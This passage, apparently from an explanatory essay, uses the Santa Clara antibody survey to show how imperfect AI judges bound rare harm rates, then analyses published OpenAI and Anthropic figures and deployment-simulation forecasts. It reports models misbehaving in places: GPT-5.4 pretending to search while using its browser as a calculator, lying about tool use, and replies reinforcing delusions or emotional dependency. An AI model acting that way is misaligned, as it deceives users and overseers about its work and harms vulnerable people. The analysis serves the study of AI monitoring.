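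The new specimens were the best part of the team's case. Even at a specificity of 99.2%, the survey would produce only about 27 false positives, leaving 23 of the 50 positives unexplained. Some of the other arguments were weaker. The team pointed out that a prevalence of zero was hard to reconcile with about 1,000 confirmed cases, but 1,000 cases among 1.9 million residents is about 0.05%, or fewer than two people in a sample of 3,330. The team also argued, mistakenly, that having no true positives would require a test with perfect sensitivity. If nobody in the sample had caught the virus, there would be no infections for the test to miss.

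The reply also gave results for the 60 participants who reported losing their sense of smell in the previous two weeks, 13 of whom tested positive. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce only about one false positive among 60 people. Unless another illness caused both the symptom and the false positives, most of those 13 results were probably right. Twelve true positives would put the prevalence among the volunteers at about 0.4% after allowing for missed infections. A prevalence of zero is therefore hard to believe whatever the test's specificity, but 0.4% is well below the estimate of 1.2%.

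### When specificity varies between studies

The narrower interval depends on combining the 13 samples as if the test had the same false-positive rate in all of them, which looks doubtful given the counts. Seven samples, with 2,412 specimens, contained no false positives. The other six, with 912 specimens, contained all 16, a rate of 1.8%. At that rate, the survey would have produced about 58 false positives. Splitting the samples after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but someone still has to decide which samples resemble the residents of Santa Clara County.

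Some of the variation can be explained. Two false positives came from 31 patients with unusually high levels of rheumatoid factor, an antibody associated with arthritis, and such patients are rare in the general population. Six came from specimens collected during the pandemic, which may have included undetected infections. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, two of whose four authors also worked on the survey, suggests that most of the apparent false positives were really infections. But the revised study lists 16 false positives, 10 of which came from specimens collected before the pandemic.

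Gelman and Carpenter handle this variation with a hierarchical model. Each study has its own specificity, and the model assumes that these specificities come from a common distribution:

ln(specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)) ~ normal(μ, σ)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct negative result, about 5.3 for a specificity of 99.5%. The mean μ describes a typical study, and the standard deviation σ measures how much studies differ. The survey counts as one more study, whose specificity nobody has measured directly. Combining the samples is correct if σ is zero, because all studies then have the same specificity. If σ is large, we can learn little about the survey's specificity from other studies. Sensitivity has its own μ and σ.

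Only three studies measured sensitivity, so the prior on σ matters. Gelman and Carpenter tried two priors, both bell curves cut off at zero, with scales of 1 and 0.3. If typical sensitivity is about 80%, a σ of 1 means roughly two-thirds of studies would have sensitivities between 60% and 92%. A σ of 0.3 narrows that range to 78% to 87%.

| Prior scale for σ | Specificity in the survey | Sensitivity in the survey | Prevalence |
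|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% to 100% | 6.5% to 100% | 0% to 16% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% to 99.9% | 62% to 96% | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The specificity interval hardly changes between the two rows. The upper limit of 16% comes from allowing the test to miss more than nine infections in ten, which Gelman and Carpenter consider unrealistic. When they varied the two priors separately, they could rule out extremely high prevalence only if the sensitivity prior had a scale of 0.5 or less, but they could use a weak prior for specificity. The lower limit was fairly stable unless the prior forced the specificities to be almost identical.

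Even under the stronger prior, the specificity interval is about as wide as the 98.7% to 99.8% interval Bennett and Steyvers calculated from the first 401 specimens. Allowing specificity to vary between studies therefore removed nearly all the precision that 2,900 extra specimens had seemed to add. With the fitted values of μ and σ, about two-thirds of studies would have a specificity between 98.9% and 99.7%. Over that range, the expected number of false positives in the survey runs from about 9 to 36.

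### Exact intervals for small counts

Another group of methods avoids both priors and normal approximations. Toulis tests combinations of false-positive rate, sensitivity and prevalence one at a time:

1. Choose a combination, such as a false-positive rate of 1.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of zero.
2. Use the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of every possible set of counts in the survey and the two validation samples.
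3. Add up the probabilities of all the sets that are no more likely than the one observed.
4. Reject the combination if the total is 5% or less, and otherwise keep it.

The combination in the first step predicts about 6 false positives among the 401 uninfected specimens, 177 positives among 197 infected ones, and 50 positives in the survey. The observed counts were 2, 178 and 50, which are close enough for the method to keep it. A prevalence of zero is therefore compatible with the first data. The highest prevalence in any combination that survives is about 2%. If the false-positive rate really is 0.5%, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.5%. Toulis favours this narrower range, partly because zero infections in a county of two million people defies common sense, but the exact method itself doesn't justify it. (The ranges describe the people tested, so extending them to the county requires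 a further step.)

*Exact Inference* starts from the prevalence instead. For each candidate prevalence, the method simulates surveys with many combinations of positive rate, sensitivity and specificity that are compatible with it and lie within 99.9% intervals from the data. It rejects the candidate only if the observed result would be too unusual under every combination. The cut-off is 4.7% rather than 5%, to allow for the chance that one of the three intervals misses the true value.

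The paper also tests the usual methods on simulated surveys with a prevalence of 1.2% and a specificity of 99.6%. With 371 uninfected specimens, nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence 89% of the time using the standard error formula, 90% using the bootstrap, and 98% using the exact method. With 3,324 specimens, all three methods reached at least 94%. Using the larger number of specimens, the exact interval for the real survey was 0.68% to 1.87%, almost the same as the team's bootstrap interval. The choice of method then mattered much less than the decision to pool the 13 samples.

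DiCiccio and colleagues likewise found that standard intervals contained the true prevalence only about 90% of the time in simulations based on the first data. Approximate intervals built by testing each candidate prevalence in turn contained it close to 95% of the time and were not much wider. The version with guaranteed coverage contained it nearly every time and was about 40% wider than the standard interval.

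### Why the upper limit survived

The table compares the unweighted 95% intervals. The middle column gives the number of uninfected specimens behind the specificity estimate.

| Analysis | Specimens | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and Steyvers | 401 | 0.27% | 1.72% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, no variation between studies | 401 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Toulis | 401 | 0% | 2% |
| *Exact Inference* | 371 | 0% | 2.06% |
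| DiCiccio and colleagues, guaranteed coverage | 401 | 0% | 2.6% to 2.8% |
| Bendavid and colleagues, revised | 3,324 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| *Exact Inference* | 3,324 | 0.68% | 1.87% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, stronger prior | 3,324 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, weak prior | 3,324 | 0% | 16% |

Apart from the last row, every upper limit is between 1.7% and 2.8%. The lower limits range from zero, meaning no evidence of infection, to 0.7%, or about 14,000 infected residents. In the two exact analyses by the same authors, the additional specimens raised the lower limit from zero to 0.68% but reduced the upper limit only from 2.06% to 1.87%.

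The reason is that specificity cannot exceed 100%. The estimated false-positive rate of 0.5% could be too low by a percentage point or more, which would reduce the estimated prevalence to zero, but it could be too high by at most half a point. If every positive were real, a sensitivity of 82.8% would imply a prevalence of 1.8%. Using the upper end of the interval for the positive rate (2.0%) and the lower end for sensitivity (76%) gives 2.6%. The study protocol for England's REACT survey also assumed perfect specificity when calculating what prevalence each area's sample could rule out.

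The criticized announcement made a claim about the lower limit, that infections were at least 50 times as common as confirmed cases. NCRC's *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, a Johns Hopkins University review of the study, accepted that prevalence was probably below 5% but found that the data did not support the claim of dramatic under-reporting. The study's first abstract stated that infection "is much more widespread" than the case count indicated, but Bendavid and colleagues (2021) softened this to "was likely more widespread" in the journal version.

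Other assumptions could still change the upper limit. Weighting the volunteers to match the county raised it from 1.8% to 4.7% in the revised study, and to 5.3% in *Exact Inference*. Hispanic residents were 26% of the county but 8% of the sample, and 4.9% of Hispanic participants tested positive, compared with 1.0% of white participants. A few positive tests in an under-represented group therefore had a large effect on the weighted estimate. Weighting also can't correct for who chose to volunteer. People who suspected they had been ill may have been keener to take part, which would make the estimate too high. Essential workers may have had less time to drive to a test site, which could make even the upper limit too low.

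### What is different for an AI judge

An AI developer can use the same ceiling, but it is much looser when harm is rare. In Santa Clara, an estimated third or so of the positives were false, so counting them all as real raised the estimated prevalence only from 1.2% to 1.8%. In the running example, about 93% of the flags are false, so the ceiling is 13.5 times the true rate.

The required precision differs even more. An error of one percentage point in specificity was enough to reduce the estimated infections in Santa Clara to zero, while an error of only 0.008 points would do the same to the judge's estimated harm rate. A validation effort large enough to settle the Santa Clara dispute would still be far too small for a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer's much larger sample doesn't help, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the judge.

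The developer has a major advantage over the antibody survey because experts can read the flagged conversations. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the probability that a positive result in Santa Clara was correct could be almost anything from 0% to 100%. *Exact Inference* recommends that future surveys give everyone who tests positive an independent second test, which would remove almost all the false positives. In an antibody survey, the second test is another blood test with errors of its own, while the developer needs only about 18 hours of reading. The developer can also draw conversations at random from its records instead of relying on volunteers.

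Missed cases are harder to deal with in both settings. The Santa Clara team measured sensitivity on specimens from patients who had been ill enough to get a diagnosis, and acknowledged that the test might miss more of the mild infections. If it caught only 60% of all infections, the ceiling of 1.8%, which assumes perfect specificity, would rise to 2.5%. A known-harm set built from user complaints has the same weakness, because it leaves out harms that nobody reported, and the judge may miss more of those.

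## What the harm rates published for deployed assistants support

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rates for their own assistants that come close to the 1 in 10,000 of the running example. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues put severe reality distortion potential at 0.076% of Claude conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. In March 2026, its judge classified 5.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking as reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 3.7 as giving unsafe help with self-harm or suicide.

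None of these publications gives the judge's sensitivity or specificity on ordinary traffic, but the low flag rates limit how common false alarms can be. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so a judge that flags 3.7 replies per 100,000 has a false-positive rate of at most 3.7 per 100,000. To show the same limit with a validation study, experts would have to read about 81,000 harmless replies and find that the judge had flagged none of them. The share of harms the judge misses is still unknown, and the ceiling on the harm rate (flag rate divided by sensitivity) depends on it.

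| Published figure | Rate per 100,000 | Specificity is at least | Ceiling if the judge catches 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT messages | 10 | 99.99% | 12.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Severe reality distortion potential, Claude conversations | 76 | 99.92% | 95 | 152 | 380 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, GPT-5.4 replies | 5.2 | 99.995% | 6.5 | 10.4 | 26 |
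| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, GPT-5.4 replies | 3.7 | 99.996% | 4.6 | 7.4 | 18.5 |

The table treats each rate as the share of traffic that the judge flagged. That is correct for the last three rows, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it derived its October estimate from flags. Even with a specificity of 99.996%, all of the self-harm flags could be false.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

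The October figures count signs of distress in what users write, so they aren't harm rates for ChatGPT. To get a harm rate, a developer would have to multiply the share of messages with such signs by the share of those that receive a bad reply. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. It also reports that compliance rose from 27% to 92% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

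OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the published numbers significantly when the conversations are this rare, and that its figures may change materially as its methods develop. In its footnote on rare diseases, it adds that it has to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall (sensitivity). Favoring recall is right for an upper bound, but the footnote doesn't include the recall achieved. If the system catches half of the relevant messages, the upper bound is 0.02%, and if it catches a tenth, the upper bound is 0.1%.

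The judge probably misses some cases. In a post on how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. A judge that reads one message at a time would miss many of these. The 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians doesn't measure how reliably such signs are recognised, because the clinicians were rating ChatGPT's replies. Nobody has published how often they agreed that a user was showing signs of psychosis.

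The figure for users, 0.07% a week, is even more sensitive to false alarms than the figure for messages. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of over 800 million weekly users, or roughly 22 messages per user per week. If OpenAI counts a user after a single flagged message, each user has on average about 22 chances a week to set off a false alarm. A false alarm on one message in 31,000, at random, would then produce the whole 0.07%.

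Judging from the two figures together, each flagged user seems to have about three flagged messages a week. If the flags were scattered at random, flagging 0.01% of messages would reach about 0.22% of users, three times the published share. This clustering is only weak evidence that the flags are right, because somebody in a real crisis would probably produce several such messages, but so would a novelist working on a paranoid character.

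The 65% improvement gives slightly better evidence about a different judge, the one that rates replies. If the number of false flags stayed the same, the total could fall by 65% only if at least 65% of the original flags were right. But false flags may have fallen too, because OpenAI used the same guidelines to train the model and to track its performance. The new model may have learned to write harmless replies that the judge is less likely to flag by mistake.

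Setting the October figures beside the March 2026 rates shows how much depends on the definition:

| Subject | Messages with signs of it, October 2025, per 100,000 | Bad replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania; delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 10 | 5.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 30 | 32.1 |

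The two columns probably measure different things. Williams and colleagues looked only at Thinking models, five months later, and a reply can encourage dependency when the user has shown no sign of it. If the columns were comparable, the last row would mean that nearly every message from an emotionally reliant user gets a reply that encourages harmful dependency. That is hard to believe of a successor to a model that scored 97% on OpenAI's difficult test of the same subject. Dividing one column by the other therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails a person in distress, which is the number most readers would want.

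### Anthropic's "fewer than one in a thousand"

Sharma and colleagues conclude that severe reality distortion potential occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They disclose enough about their judge to test this upper bound.

In the judge's first stage, Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent. It sent 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations (7.35%) to the second stage, where Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 as severe for reality distortion. That is 0.076% of all conversations and about 1% of those Opus read.

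A 95% interval for that figure, of the kind the paper uses, runs from about 0.072% to 0.081%. It estimates the rate Haiku and Opus would have found if they had read all of that week's conversations instead of 1.5 million of them. It doesn't account for severe conversations that either model missed, or for mild ones that Opus rated as severe. The authors warn against reading their results as "high-precision estimates".

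If none of the severe flags is false, the two stages together must catch at least 76% of severe conversations for the claim to hold, since 0.076% ÷ 0.76 is 0.1%. The screener keeps 88% of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind, which the paper rounds to almost 90%. If it keeps 88% to 90% of the severe ones, Opus has to catch 84% to 86% of those that reach it. False flags would lower the share that the two stages together must catch, to 38% if half the severe flags were wrong.

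The paper's validation can't show whether Opus meets that requirement. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for kinds of distortion and four for circumstances that make distortion more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. That makes 350 ratings, but only 50 concern reality distortion. Opus matched the person's rating exactly in 74% of the 350 and came within one level in 96%. The paper doesn't state how many of the 50 conversations the person rated as severe for reality distortion, or how many of those Opus also rated severe.

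Testing Opus's sensitivity directly would take few conversations. If Opus caught all of 20 randomly chosen severe conversations, or 31 of 32, its sensitivity would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. The existing 50 conversations may include a fair number of severe ones, because the researchers oversampled conversations that an earlier version of the classifier had rated severe. But a set chosen that way under-represents severe conversations that the classifier misses, so it would overstate the judge's sensitivity.

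Agreement within one level can't support the claim, because it counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreeing, and a small amount of confusion between the two would make the claim false. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 245 conversations, or some 6,100 in the sample, were rated as having moderate reality distortion potential. The claim is false if the sample contains 1,500 severe conversations, 360 more than Opus found. Even if every "severe" rating was right, the sample would reach that number if 6% of the conversations rated "moderate" were actually severe.

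Even an exact agreement figure for these two levels wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose that Opus gets 90% of them right. There are two ways to read that:

| What the 10% error means | Truly severe conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus mislabels 10% of truly severe conversations as moderate and 10% of truly moderate ones as severe | about 520 | 0.035% |
| 10% of its "severe" ratings should be moderate and 10% of its "moderate" ratings should be severe | about 1,640 | 0.109% |

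Under the first reading, the published rate is more than twice the true rate, and under the second, the claim fails. Telling them apart requires publishing the full table of Opus's ratings against the person's, along with each conversation's probability of selection.

A looser upper bound of about 0.55%, or 1 in 180, has better support. It assumes that Opus never rates a severe conversation below "moderate", so the severe ones are all among the roughly 7,260 that it rated moderate or severe. It also allows for the 12% that the screener misses. The assumption about Opus may not hold, since 13 of the 350 ratings were off by two levels or more, and the paper doesn't report in which direction.

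The evidence on the screener is also limited. The researchers ran both stages on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, then counted the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe but the screener had removed. No person labelled the conversations, so the calculation leaves out any severe conversation that both models missed. Conversations with feedback also differ from ordinary ones. The screener removed 78% of them, compared with 93% of ordinary traffic. At the published rate, 5,000 ordinary conversations would contain about four severe ones. The feedback sample probably contained more, but the paper doesn't give the number.

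Sharma and colleagues found some false flags without anyone reading a conversation. A language model grouped similar conversations and summarized each group. On the scale for users who treat the AI as an authority, one of the most common groups was users who made the AI call *them* "Master". The researchers attribute this to an imperfect classifier. Group summaries can expose a systematic mistake like that one, but not a few hundred borderline ratings spread over many groups.

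The study also reports that users appeared to adopt a false belief or act on one in 0.048% of the sample, or about 720 of 1.5 million conversations. The researchers consider this a likely lower bound, because people can act on a delusion without mentioning it to the chatbot. But false flags could push the figure above the true rate, and the classifier had little validation. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections while they searched for those examples. However, a false-positive rate of less than 0.05% would be enough to produce all 720 flags, and a rate that low could easily go unnoticed in such a search.

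The average also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall even though conversations about relationships would be no safer. An upper bound of one in a thousand across all conversations is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low in the conversations where people are most at risk.

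### Forecasts that share a judge with the outcome

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

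OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, a typical measured rate would be 15 or 6.7. In one of the worst errors, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

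The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Overall, the revised forecasts from the simulation were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. However, they were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

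This comparison tests the simulation but not the judge, because the same judge produced both the forecast and the outcome. Say 1 reply in 100,000 is actually harmful, and the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4 harmless ones per 100,000. The forecast and the outcome would both be 4.8 per 100,000, nearly five times the true rate. If the judge instead caught 20% of harmful replies and raised no false alarms, both would be 0.2 per 100,000, a fifth of the true rate.

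Using the same judge for the simulation and the deployment can even make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the simulation predicts 1 harmful reply per 100,000 and the true rate is 4. If the judge catches 80% of harmful replies and raises 10 false flags per 100,000 replies in both settings, the measured rates are 10.8 and 13.2 per 100,000. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of only 1.2, when it is actually off by a factor of 4.

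For some kinds of misbehaviour, the results rule out a high, constant rate of false flags. The measured rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. If the false-positive rate was the same for both models, false flags could account for at most 65 of the 207. By contrast, the measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm was 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7 per 100,000 in four successive models. These similar rates could mean that the models handled the subject about equally well, but a judge making the same few false alarms each time would produce much the same results.

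Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are the rates at which the judge flags replies. They reused judges that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. They describe these judges as possibly imperfect but give no error rates. With about 700,000 conversations, 3.7 per 100,000 comes to roughly 26 flagged replies and 5.2 per 100,000 to about 36. If the privacy rules allowed it, an expert could read all of them in an hour or two and measure the judges' precision in two of the report's most serious categories.

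The GPT-5.4 results weaken the case for using a forecast as an upper bound, which assumes that the judge's flag rate after release is unlikely to be much higher. The measured rate was higher than the forecast for 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, lower for 7 and equal for 1. Replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs had a measured rate of 5.2 against a forecast of 3.1, and those that encourage emotional dependency had a rate of 32.1 against 10.6. Multiplying every forecast by 3.6 would have made it at least as high as the measured rate for every kind except the calculator trick, which needed a factor of 21. The 3.6 was calculated from these outcomes, so it would have to be tested on the next model.

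The rates also cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone who is ashamed of a conversation might well choose a temporary chat. The GPT-5.4 figures come from two weeks in March. For the earlier models, a typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, so a bound for those two weeks may not hold for April.

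### Repeating the test on public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in production.

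Forecasts from the old WildChat conversations were better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report that they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. But the errors varied widely. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, and that errors were far larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

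This comparison has the same limitation as the first. GPT-5 Thinking judged both sets of replies, and Sheahan and Carroll treat the production rates as the true rates. Their results show that 2023 conversations can substitute for 2026 conversations to some extent, but neither data set can show whether the judge's flags correspond to real harm without human labels.

They do worry about the judge in another part of the study, where GPT-5.4 Thinking rated 15 models from four companies and might have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check can't detect a preference that the two share.

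WildChat may be most useful for an upper bound because it is public. Privacy prevents experts from reading most production conversations, but anyone can read these. If a judge flagged 5 replies per 100,000, an outside group could check every flag in minutes, then read a random sample of the unflagged replies to look for misses. The conversations are old and mostly short, so the errors measured on them might not carry over to current traffic, but this check would still provide more information about judge errors than any of the three publications discloses.

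A sample of 100,000 replies is too small to reliably detect the rarest harms. One flag in the sample is a rate of 0.001%, but Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour has to occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This threshold is the same as the zero-event bound, and it is close to the rate of unsafe self-harm replies that the judge found in production.

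### Behaviour too rare for the sample

One result in the paper by Williams and colleagues does take the form of an upper bound. They looked for kinds of misaligned behaviour that nobody had been tracking, and predicted that GPT-5.4 would show none at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The threshold comes from a calculation with four inputs:

1. The sample contains about 700,000 items.
2. The audit notices any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
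3. There are at most 10 new kinds.
4. The total chance of error is 5%, so each kind gets 0.5%.

A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 replies, or about 1 in 35,000, would occur 20 times in the sample on average, and fewer than 10 times only 0.5% of the time. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. If the assumptions hold, none occurred at a rate above about 1 in 35,000.

The calculation is sound and splits the 5% correctly. The result depends mostly on the second input, and the evidence for that input is that the audit, run afterwards on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have discovered the calculator trick before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. If the audit recognised only one in ten occurrences of something subtler, and still needed to recognise 10 of them, the ceiling would rise to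 about 1 in 3,500. The developer could measure how reliably the audit finds unfamiliar misbehaviour by planting examples in the sample and counting how many kinds it reports.

OpenAI puts the limit of deployment simulation at about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial testing for rarer behaviour. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten of these failures daily. A simulation of a million conversations would contain none about 90% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, the lowest upper bound it could then support would be 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.
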